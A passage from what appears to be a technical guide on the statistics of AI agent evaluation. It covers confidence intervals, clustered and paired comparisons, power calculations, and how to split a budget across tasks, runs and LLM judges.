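Repeated runs show how much an agent's results vary, and that variation can be used to calculate a confidence interval for its score. Anyone choosing between two agents also needs an interval for the difference between their scores, which is often much narrower when the agents are compared task by task.

### One score

Miller's standard error uses the results on the n tasks, s₁ to sₙ, and their average s̄:

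SE = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

If every result is a pass or a fail and the pass rate is p, the standard error is almost exactly √(p(1 − p)/n). For agent A, √(0.62 × 0.38/200) gives the standard error of 3.4 points used earlier, and 1.96 standard errors on either side of 62% give the interval of 55% to 69%.

The shorter formula doesn't work for partial credit. An agent that earned 0.6 on each of 200 tasks would show no variation between tasks, yet the shorter formula would give it a standard error of 3.5 points. Miller found this mistake in the Llama 3 technical report, where it probably made some intervals too wide.

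### Average the runs of each task first

Suppose agent A attempts each of the 200 tasks five times and passes 620 of the 1,000 runs. The evaluator should average the five results for each task, then apply the formula to the 200 averages. With the invented variances from earlier, this gives a standard error of 2.8 points and an interval of 56% to 68%. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent gives a standard error of only 1.5 points and an interval of 59% to 65%.

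The second calculation is wrong because all five runs of a task share its difficulty. If an agent always passes a task, the last four runs add no information beyond the first. With 100 runs per task, the pooled formula would give a standard error of 0.3 points, but the true standard error cannot fall below 2.6 points without new tasks.

Mustahsan and colleagues warn against pooling runs, but one of their formulas divides by the number of tasks times the number of runs. GPT-5 scored 44.2% on the 26 questions of GAIA Level 3, with 64 runs per question. The formula gives a standard error of 1.2 points for that score, while the published intraclass correlation (ICC) implies one of about 7.8 points.

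The same rule applies to anything else an evaluator measures several times within a task. *TerraBench* (2026), which tests agents on Earth-system data, does not count an agent's tool steps or output fields as separate samples. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests, three judges scored every run, which produced 4,806 assessments across all the models, but the intervals are still based on 178 tasks.

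### Tasks that share a source

Tasks can also resemble each other. A benchmark's author might write 40 templates, such as "move this flight to a day when the fare is higher", and create five tasks from each by changing the names and dates. An agent that fails one version will often fail the others. If each group has m tasks and the correlation between results in the same group is ρ, the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of

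√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With five tasks per template and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is multiplied by √2.2, or about 1.5. Agent A's would rise from 3.4 to 5.1 points, and its interval would run from 52% to 72%. The 200 tasks would provide about as much information as 91 unrelated ones.

Miller's clustered standard error is calculated directly from the results, so evaluators don't have to know the correlation in advance. The calculation adds up the results' deviations from the average within each group, then squares each group's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, with that root then divided by n. Deviations within a group mostly cancel if the results are unrelated, but they add up if an agent does well or badly on whole groups, which makes the standard error larger.

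Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks, using Anthropic models. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation within two other kinds of group. In GSM-Symbolic, where each template produces many versions of a school mathematics problem, the correlation was 0.74, so five versions per template would double the standard error. For tasks from the same code repository in SWE-bench Verified, it was only about 0.03.

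Even a low correlation between questions in the same group can widen an interval considerably when the groups are large. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, studied the ten best models on one leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the correlation within subjects was 0.036. The published figures imply that accounting for this correlation widens the interval around the 6.6-point gap between the two models from about ±0.9 to ±4.9 points.

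That wider interval is not appropriate if another version of the benchmark would cover the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, because the choice of subjects then adds no uncertainty. Qiu tested this on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by drawing many smaller test sets from it. The 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when each draw used a random selection of subjects and difficulty levels, and 99% of the time when the mix stayed fixed. Booking tasks written from templates are usually more like the random selection, because another author would have thought of other templates.

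Even clustered intervals contain the true score too rarely when there are few groups. Qiu drew 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from ten templates, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. With 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories, resampling whole repositories reached 53%, because two repositories are too few to show how much repositories differ. Qiu raised coverage to between 93% and 98% by estimating the correlation from other data, such as earlier systems' results, and widening the ordinary interval by the factor above.

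### Small task sets

The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which describes an average of many independent results well but can be badly wrong for a few. For an agent that passes all of its 20 tasks, the standard error is zero and the interval is 100% to 100%. If it passes 19, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both problems on a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the mathematical basis for the normal approximation.)

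Less obvious errors remain with larger sets of tasks. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations of agents whose true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. One reason is that the formula estimates the spread from the observed pass rate. An agent with a true rate of 95% sometimes passes every task by luck, and the interval then has zero width. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed results, has the same weakness, because resampling 20 passes always gives 20 passes.

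A better choice for pass-or-fail results is the Wilson interval. It includes every possible true rate for which the observed rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that belongs to that true rate. For an observed rate p and z = 1.96, its ends are

( p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ) / (1 + z²/n)

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval that treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand. It takes the middle 95% of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures. The two methods give nearly the same answers:

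| Tasks passed | Normal | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% |
| 124 of 200 | 55% to 69% | 55% to 68% | 55% to 68% |

The choice makes almost no difference for agent A, but it matters a lot for scores on subsets of 20 or 30 tasks, such as cancellations or refunds, which many evaluations also report.

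The Wilson interval needs one pass or fail per task, so it doesn't fit scores averaged over several runs or benchmarks with groups of related tasks. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small grouped benchmarks, only the intervals from a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage. The same model should suit repeated runs, with each task treated as a group of runs.

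### Comparing A and B

The simplest way to compare two agents is to treat their scores as independent. The standard error of the difference is then √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(3.4² + 3.3²), or 4.8 points, and B's 5-point lead has an interval of −4.4 to 14.4.

This calculation ignores that A and B attempted the same tasks. If the sample includes many easy tasks, both scores are too high, but the difference between them is hardly affected. A paired comparison accounts for this by taking one difference per task: +1 on the 30 tasks that only B passed, −1 on the 20 that only A passed, and 0 on the other 150. These differences have a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 50/200 − 0.05², or 0.2475. The standard error is √(0.2475/200), or 3.5 points, and the interval runs from −1.9 to 11.9 points.

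Pairing costs nothing and usually helps. In 40 comparisons between open models, Kotawala found that the unpaired variance was typically 2.15 times the paired one. For A and B, the ratio is about 1.8. Someone who has only the published scores can still do the paired calculation if the evaluators also report the correlation between the two agents' results, as Miller recommends:

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

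The correlation between A's and B's verdicts is 0.46, which again gives 3.5 points.

Pass-or-fail results also allow an exact test, named after the statistician Quinn McNemar, which uses only the tasks where the verdicts differ and treats each of them as a fair coin toss. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, gives the formula for b tasks that only one agent passes and c that only the other passes:

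p = 2 × Σ (b + c choose i) × (1/2)^(b + c), for i from 0 to the smaller of b and c

For counts of 20 and 30, p is about 0.20, the same as for the 50 coin tosses described earlier. This result doesn't show that the agents are equal, because the interval also includes a lead of almost 12 points for B.

The exact test matters most when the agents rarely differ. Suppose B passes five tasks that A fails, and A passes none that B fails. The exact p-value is 0.06. A bootstrap over all 200 tasks gives about 0.01, because nearly every resample contains at least one of B's five wins and none can contain a win for A. In *Lost in the Request*, 20 of 114 comparisons had fewer than ten tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. The choice of test matters much less with 500 tasks. Kotawala simulated five tests at that size, and all had false-positive rates within about a percentage point of the intended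 5%.

For graded scores such as a rubric's 0.75, evaluators can use a paired bootstrap. They draw 200 tasks at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap between the agents. They repeat this 10,000 times, and the range that holds the middle 95% of the gaps is the interval. All of a task's scores must be drawn together. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which measures unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, runs each task three times under each of two conditions and resamples all six runs as a unit. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many tasks, but it is convenient for scores with no easy formula for the interval. The software library *evalci* (2026) runs the exact and bootstrap tests and reports an interval with each result.

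### What more runs do to the difference

In the invented example, the variance of 0.2475 has two parts. Task variance accounts for 0.06, because some tasks suit B better and others suit A. The other 0.1875 comes from chance in the two agents' runs and the judge's calls. If both agents attempt every task five times, with one judge call per run, the chance part falls to 0.0375 and the standard error becomes √(0.0975/200), or 2.2 points. If B's lead stayed at 5 points, its interval would run from 0.7 to 9.3 and exclude zero.

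The agents' separate intervals would still overlap, at 56% to 68% for A and 62% to 72% for B, so such overlap is not evidence that a difference is due to chance.

Wang (December 2025, revised 2026) measured two parts of this variance for more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang calls the part from repeated answers "prediction noise", the part from the choice of questions "data noise", and their sum "total noise". In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. Language models train on similar data and tend to do badly on the same questions, so pairing removes much of the data noise but not the prediction noise.

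Averaging several answers per question can therefore make a comparison much more sensitive. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
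| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Wang saw the same effect on SWE-bench Verified when comparing two training methods that started from the same model. With one prediction per task, the paired gap was 1.7 standard errors. After averaging over five neighbouring training checkpoints, it was 3.5.

Wang also found a rule of thumb for comparisons with one answer per question. For two models with similar scores, the variance of the paired difference is about p(1 − p), where p is either model's score. The standard error of the difference is then roughly the standard error of a single score. The standard error of A's score is 3.4 points, close to the 3.5 that the full calculation gives for the difference. A reader who sees only two similar scores on the same 200 tasks can treat a gap of less than about 7 points as weak evidence that the models differ.

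The rule follows from assuming that two models have the same chance u of solving any given question, and that u varies between questions according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, so that most questions are either very easy or very hard. The variance of the difference on one question is then 2u(1 − u), which averages exactly p(1 − p) over all the questions. Wang found that this distribution fits the real results well.

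The variance is higher than the rule gives on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, and much lower when two systems give mostly the same answers. All of Wang's data come from tests with objectively correct answers, so the rule may not hold for scores from a judge.

Data noise can also dominate when two agents are good at different things. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 software tasks, graded almost entirely by programs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, and the paired interval for the 3.6-point gap was −1.4 to 9.7. On 14 tasks, the two models' scores differed by 40 points or more, with each model ahead on some of them. Based on the published figures, most of the remaining uncertainty appears to come from the choice of tasks, so more runs would narrow this interval only slightly.

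To estimate run variance, evaluators should calculate it separately for each task and then average across tasks. Many instead run the whole benchmark a few times and take the standard deviation of the total scores. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the per-task estimate.

### Judge errors the interval leaves out

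All these intervals describe how often this judge would pass the agents, and they don't account for systematic error in its verdicts. In the invented example, A really succeeded on 112 tasks and B on 110, so the true difference on those tasks was one point in A's favour. The interval from five runs each, 0.7 to 9.3 points in B's favour, excludes that value. The wider interval from one run each includes it only because it is less precise.

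The choice of judge is missing as well. *K-Bench* compares models only on runs of the same task scored by the same judge, and describes this as cancelling both task difficulty and the judge's calibration. But this pairing doesn't cancel the agent-specific bias described earlier.

Suppose that B's lead over A varies across plausible judges with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the five-run comparison then rises from 2.2 to √(2.2² + 3²), or 3.7 points, and the interval becomes −2.3 to 12.3. Estimating the variation across judges requires several judges. A later section covers correcting for errors the judges share.

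### Verdicts from pairwise judging

With pairwise judging, each task already produces a comparison, but the same rule about averaging applies. Suppose the judge compares A's and B's trajectories on 200 tasks in both orders:

| Result over the two orders | Tasks | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| B wins both | 104 | 1 |
| Each wins once | 48 | 0.5 |
| A wins both | 48 | 0 |

B's average score is 64%, where 50% would mean the agents perform equally well. The standard deviation of the 200 task scores gives a standard error of 2.9 points and an interval of 58% to 70%. Treating the 400 verdicts as independent would give a standard error of 2.4 points, which is too small because the two verdicts on each task are about the same pair of trajectories.

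The 48 split results count as ties here, and evaluators need to decide in advance how to score them. If they drop the ties, B wins 104 of 152 tasks, or 68%. That figure measures only how often B wins when the judge has a consistent preference, so it can make a small advantage look large if most tasks are ties. Counting ties as half a win keeps all 200 tasks in the score. An exact test leaves out the ties either way and uses only B's 104 wins and 48 losses.

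If two agents each run a task five times, the judge can compare 25 pairs of trajectories, but these pairs reuse the same ten runs, so they are not 25 independent results. A bootstrap accounts for this dependence if it resamples whole tasks, keeping each task's runs, presentation orders and judge calls together. The same method works when one agent faces several opponents on the same prompts.

### Comparing many agents

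Ten agents form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about two significant differences on average. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs, each interval extends 3.26 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. The interval for B's lead over A, from five runs each, would become −2.2 to 12.2 and no longer exclude zero.

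Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni's and finds at least as many differences. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. With p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.30, the limits are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two differences are significant. Bonferroni's method would use 0.0167 for all three, and only the first would be significant.

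The number of comparisons to correct for depends on the question. A team that planned only to compare A with B needs no correction, even if eight other agents appear in the same table. A team that tries B with six prompts and reports the best one has made six comparisons. Kotawala recommends choosing the set of comparisons before seeing any p-values.

Kotawala measured how often published rankings depend on small gaps. In 40 comparisons among five older open models, 11 gaps were smaller than 2.8 standard errors, the threshold at which an evaluation would detect a gap 80% of the time. A Bonferroni correction raised the number to 14. Every gap of 2 points or less was below the threshold, although some of these benchmarks have thousands of questions. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighbours were below it, and six were when Kotawala grouped the questions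 by subject.

Leaderboards usually print one interval beside each model, but no single interval per model is right for every comparison. Wang gives the example of two models that give almost identical answers, and a third whose answers are very different. The difference in score between the two similar models is much less uncertain than the difference between either of them and the third. Publishing each model's results on every task lets readers calculate the interval for the pair they want to compare.

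Tiers can also be more informative than ranks. Vrdoljak and colleagues used paired comparisons to divide their seven models into four tiers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra share the top tier, Claude Fable 5.1 is in the second, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is in the third. The last three models, which are too close to rank, make up the fourth.

Repeated checking causes a similar problem. If a team adds tasks in batches and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Kotawala also applied a stricter test that remains valid however often someone looks at the data. Under that test, one more MMLU-Pro gap lost significance, even though its ordinary p-value was only 0.00006.

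## Planning how many tasks, runs, judge calls and judges

Before starting an evaluation, an evaluator can use rough values for the variances behind a confidence interval to work out how small a difference the evaluation could detect, and whether more tasks, agent runs, judge calls or judges would help most.

### What 200 tasks can detect

The power of an evaluation is the probability that it detects a true difference of a stated size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference it detects with a chosen power, usually 80%.

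Miller derives this from the standard error. Suppose B's true lead over A is δ and the measured lead has a standard error of s. The measured lead is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96s. Over repetitions of the evaluation it varies around δ with a standard deviation of s, so it clears that threshold 80% of the time if δ lies 0.84s above it. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × s = 2.80 × s

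For a paired comparison, let T, R and C be the variances that tasks, agent runs and judge calls contribute to the difference between the two agents. With n tasks, k runs per task and m judge calls per run, s² is (T + R/k + C/(k·m))/n. Solving for n gives the sample-size formula:

n = 7.85 × (T + R/k + C/(k·m)) / δ²

For A and B, T is 0.06, and R and C together are 0.1875. With one judge call per run, the formula gives:

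| Runs per task | Minimum detectable effect with 200 tasks | Tasks needed to detect 5 points | Tasks needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 points | 780 | 2,160 |
| 5 | 6.2 points | 310 | 850 |
| Unlimited | 4.9 points | 190 | 520 |

The original evaluation, with 200 tasks and one run each, was therefore too small. If B's true lead were 5 points, the evaluation would produce a significant result only about 30% of the time. That result would also exaggerate the lead, because a measured lead must reach 6.9 points to be significant. Running each task five times raises the power to 62%.

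In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions even with no randomness in the answers, so Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new evaluation. Few agent benchmarks are that large. Related tasks raise the requirement further. If every template produces five tasks and the differences within a template have a correlation of 0.3, the requirement in the table rises from 850 tasks to about 1,870.

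The choice of δ matters most, since halving it quadruples the number of tasks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed public agent benchmarks on subsets of their tasks to find how many tasks would support the same decisions between agents without leaving too many comparisons unresolved. When any lead counted, 15% of the tasks were enough on AppWorld and 25% on tau-bench, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% left more than a quarter of the comparisons unresolved, but 35% was enough when only leads of at least 10 points counted.

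### Estimating the variances from a pilot

An evaluator can estimate T, R and C from earlier results or from a pilot with two or three runs per task. If an agent passes a task in a share p of its k runs, its estimated chance variance on that task is p(1 − p) × k/(k − 1), so two passes in three runs give 1/3. Averaging these estimates over the tasks for each agent and adding the two averages gives R + C. To estimate C alone, the evaluator regrades the saved trajectories, halves each agent's test-retest disagreement to get its judge-call variance, and adds the two variances. To estimate T, the evaluator finds the difference between the agents' average results on each task, takes the variance of these differences across tasks, and subtracts (R + C)/k.

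Stanford AIMS Lab explains that a pilot with a single run per task can't separate task variance from chance. A few runs per task are enough. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. From two or three runs on half the problems, they estimated the intraclass correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1.

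When there is no pilot data, the rule of thumb from the previous section gives a first guess. For two agents that score around 65%, the total variance with one run is about 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.23. With 200 tasks, the minimum detectable effect is then 9.4 points, compared with 9.9 from the full calculation.

This way of planning comes from generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed for exams graded by several people. In this theory, a facet is a source of variation, such as tasks or graders. A "G-study", such as the small pilot above, estimates how much variance each facet contributes. A "D-study", such as applying the sample-size formula, uses those estimates to predict the precision of designs that haven't been run.

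### The case against repeated runs

Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,000 runs per agent. They could cover 1,000 tasks once or 200 tasks five times. With N runs per agent, k of them on each task, and one judge call per run, the variance of the difference is

(k·T + R + C)/N

For a fixed total number of runs, uncertainty increases with the number of runs per task, k, so one run per task is always the most precise choice. For A and B, the minimum detectable effect would be 4.4 points with 1,000 tasks run once, compared with 6.2 points with 200 tasks run five times. A new task averages out the chance in the agents' behaviour as well as a repeat does, and also reduces the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

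In measurements by Zhou and colleagues, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on an average of 80% of the problems, so repeats had little randomness to remove. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval on a typical model's score by only 14%, and by 23% for the model that varied most.

Those percentages are for single scores. Repeated runs help more in comparisons, because pairing has already removed most of the task variance. Unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error of agent A's score from 3.4 to 2.6 points (23%), and that of the difference between A and B from 3.5 to 1.7 points (about half). Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature of 0.3 and single-turn programming problems, and they say that agents with tools need separate treatment.

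The argument also assumes that adding a task costs no more than adding a run, which is often false. A benchmark may have a fixed number of tasks. A new task for the flight-booking agent needs a realistic request, a database in the right starting state and a checked answer key. Preparing these can take an expert an hour, while another run may cost two dollars. Measures of consistency, such as pass^k, need repeated runs regardless of cost.

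### Dividing a budget

If a task costs t to write, another run of it costs r and another judge call costs c, the total cost is n × (t + k·r + k·m·c). The most precise design for a given total has

k = √( (R/T) × (t/r) ) runs per task

m = √( (C/R) × (r/c) ) judge calls per run

Zhou and colleagues give the first formula, and the second follows by the same argument. Repeats are more useful when their results vary a lot and when the level above them is expensive, so expensive tasks justify more runs per task, and expensive runs justify more judge calls per run.

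Suppose a task costs $50, a run $2 and a judge call $0.05. Both agents attempt every task, so each repeat costs $4 and each extra round of judging costs $0.10. The 0.1875 splits into a run variance R of 0.1475 and a judge-call variance C of 0.04. (Agent A accounts for 0.08 and 0.016 of these, as before.) The formulas give

k = √( (0.1475/0.06) × (50/4) ) = 5.5

m = √( (0.04/0.1475) × (4/0.10) ) = 3.3

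so the evaluator should plan five or six runs per task and three judge calls per run. These are the costs of detecting a 3-point difference with several designs:

| Runs per task | Judge calls per run | Tasks needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,160 | $117,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 990 | $62,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 850 | $60,000 |
| 5 | 3 | 800 | $57,000 |
| 6 | 3 | 760 | $57,000 |
| 10 | 3 | 660 | $62,000 |
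| 20 | 3 | 590 | $81,000 |

Three to ten runs cost at most about 10% more than the minimum, so rough estimates of the variances are good enough. Zhou and colleagues also found that the exact number of runs made little difference in their data. Five runs would have been optimal if a problem cost roughly 88 times as much as a model's answer. With five runs, the interval would be only 1.3% wider than under the best design if the true ratio were ten times higher, and 9% wider if it were ten times lower.

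Extra judge calls improve precision very little. With 200 tasks and five runs each, going from one call per run to three reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.21 to 2.15 points. The formula gives three calls only because they are cheap. Two more calls on each of the 2,000 runs cost $200, while getting the same precision from new tasks would take about 12 of them and cost over $800. For a judge that reads hundreds of screenshots at $0.50 a call, the formula gives m = 1. When three calls are used, their verdicts have to be averaged, since a majority vote measures something slightly different.

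An evaluator can also give more runs to the tasks whose results vary most. The classical method, Neyman allocation, makes the number of runs proportional to each task's standard deviation, so a task with a 50% chance of success gets 2.3 times as many runs as one with a 95% chance. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) applies this method to language models. Because the standard deviations aren't known in advance and estimating them takes runs from the same budget, it uses the first runs to estimate them and then distributes the rest, with at least one fresh run for every task.

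### Runs needed on a fixed benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues used their 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified to calculate how many complete runs of the benchmark each agent needs. Their formula is 2 × (2.80 × σ/δ)², where σ is the standard deviation of an agent's score between runs. The table uses the lowest, median and highest σ from their experiments, with 80% power at the 5% level:

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
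|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

The smallest numbers assume that the evaluator already knows σ, which one run of the whole benchmark can't reveal.

These run counts apply only to comparisons on the same 500 tasks. Because σ doesn't include variation from the choice of tasks, the formula implies that enough runs can detect any difference, however small. That is correct for comparing agents on SWE-bench Verified itself, but not for predicting which agent will fix more problems in other software.

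For A and B, nine runs per task would be enough to detect a 3-point difference on the 200 tasks themselves. No number of runs would be enough to detect that difference for new tasks of the same kind, because the minimum detectable effect never falls below 4.9 points. A report that recommends a number of runs should therefore state whether the recommendation is for comparing agents on the tasks tested or on new tasks of the same kind.

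### What more tasks cannot remove

All the calculations so far leave out the choice of judge. If J is the variance of B's lead across plausible judges, the variance of the difference becomes

(T + R/k + C/(k·m))/n + J

The previous section assumed a standard deviation of 3 points across judges. Even a standard deviation of 2 points would raise the standard error with five runs per task from 2.2 to 3.0 points, and the interval for B's lead would run from −0.8 to 10.8, which includes zero again. With unlimited tasks, the minimum detectable effect would still be 2.80 × 2, or 5.6 points.

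If three judges grade every run once, the standard error is 2.4 points and the confidence interval is 0.2 to 9.8. Calling one judge three times per run costs about the same but leaves the standard error at 2.9. Detecting a 3-point difference takes at least four judges, with more than 6,000 tasks for four judges or about 1,400 for eight.

Anand measured this term in 350,000 judgments of chatbot answers, scored from 0 to 5. The results use the generalizability coefficient, which is the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between the systems. A common target is 0.8. With one judge, the coefficient approaches a ceiling as the number of items grows, and the ceiling depends on which judges an evaluator might have picked:

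| Benchmark items | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.92 | 1 | 0.79 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 3 | 0.71 | 7 |
| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 5 | 0.60 | 25 |

The numbers of judges are calculated for 30 items. The nine-judge panel adds a deliberately weak model, an older model and a duplicate of a current model from another provider. Few evaluators would use these, so the left-hand columns give the fairer estimate. In those columns, a single judge could reach the target on two of the three benchmarks. One judge can't reach the target on MT-Bench, where the ceiling is just under 0.8.

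Better instructions can reduce the number of judges needed. On a matched set of MT-Bench items, Anand needed 18 judges with a generic rubric, but only 3 with the benchmark's own template, its 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for the mathematics, reasoning and coding questions. In a smaller test with pairwise judging, the ceiling was 0.99 and one judge was enough, as long as every pair appeared in both orders.

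Anand also reports detectable differences, such as 0.63 points for one judge and 30 MT-Bench items. The calculation uses a factor of 1.96 instead of 2.80, so an evaluation would detect a true difference of that size only about half the time. For 80% power, the detectable difference in this example is 0.90 points.

Judges can matter even more to the level of a score. On Messing's safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the judges' different reactions to particular items and prompts accounted for another 29%. Using three judges and three prompts, with one call for each combination, would have cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single judge and prompt. Using five prompts and eight calls for each combination would have cost 120 times as much as a single judge and prompt, and reduced the standard error by only another 5%.

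The 43.8% doesn't apply to the gap between two agents, because it includes general strictness and Messing's model has no term for a judge that is strict with one agent in particular. It also comes from only three judges and 141 responses, most of them clearly safe. You can learn little about judges in general from three, as a simulated example in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows. The estimated variance in strictness between three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

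To estimate J for a comparison, an evaluator can have several judges grade the same saved trajectories and calculate B's lead under each. Suppose four judges give leads of 5, 2, 7 and 4 points. The standard deviation of these leads is 2.1 points, but some of that comes from variation between judge calls. With 200 tasks and one run each, judge calls alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for judge choice. Four judges give only a rough estimate, but reporting that the lead ranges from 2 to 7 points is still more informative than reporting a narrow interval from one judge.

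An evaluator may also decide not to generalise to other judges. A company that will always use the same judge to monitor its booking agent can treat that judge as fixed and leave J out. In Kishore's example, the coefficient for a design with three models and four prompts rises from 0.93 to 0.98 when the models are treated as fixed. The higher coefficient applies only to scores from these three models.

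### Panels of judges

A panel of judges usually helps more than repeated calls to one judge. In Kishore's simulation, repeated calls to a single judge with a single prompt agreed closely, but the coefficient for one call was only 0.74 once other prompts and models counted as sources of error. Five calls raised it to 0.78. Four calls, one for each combination of two prompts and two models, raised it to 0.88. In Anand's data, too, a second call to the same judge was never the best use of the call budget. With 120 calls per system on MT-Bench items, the best design was 30 items and four judges, and with 1,080 calls it was 108 items and ten judges.

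*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested panels on judgments of sentiment and toxicity. Panels whose members differed in prompt or rating scale as well as in model always had a lower average bias than same-sized panels that differed only in model. Varying the prompt alone is less effective. Scale, a company that builds agents for businesses, found that results on the same test could shift by 10 to 15% between days, and reports that using three differently worded prompts cut the variance by at least half. Averaging three independent calls with one prompt would cut random variance by two thirds, so this result is not evidence that the different wordings helped.

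Extra judges add less information if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people. Kohli measured the average correlation φ between the judges' errors and calculated the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

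effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Five are already equivalent to about 2.0, and adding more similar judges would never raise the figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong.

The panel was also no better than its best member. On three sets of sentence pairs and one set of preference judgments, the accuracies were:

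| Items | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Identifying the best judge requires human labels, so a panel is still a reasonable choice without them. With labels, choosing a good judge may help more than adding judges. Models from different companies were not much more independent than models from the same company. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the correlation may be lower when judges check something concrete, such as a flight reservation.

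Kohli's two effective votes are compatible with Anand's finding that averaging several judges reduced the agent-specific variance almost exactly as the formula predicts, because the two measured different errors. Anand's variance is the disagreement between judges, which averages out. Kohli compared the judges with people, so the correlation includes mistakes that most judges share, and averaging does not remove those. If every available judge treats agent B's confident closing statements as true, all of them will overrate B, and the spread between their leads will not reveal it.

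*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) found an extreme case of this. Its judges predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the actual results, and 16 votes provided about as much information as two.

Panels have been tested less on agent trajectories. *AURA-Eval* (2026) compared a panel of five judges with all ten three-judge panels drawn from it, using 243 labelled samples. The five-judge panel agreed with the labels on 76.5% of the samples where it reached a decision. The panel the benchmark adopted, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 74.7%. The two most accurate three-judge panels each combined models from three companies, but differences of two or three points on 243 samples are weak evidence for any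 particular combination.

The choice of judges on a panel can also change the result. *Who Judges Matters* used judges from four older families of open models and found that varying the panel's composition changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel that represented every family equally. Evaluators should therefore choose the panel before they see the scores and publish each judge's score beside the average.

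### When one run is enough

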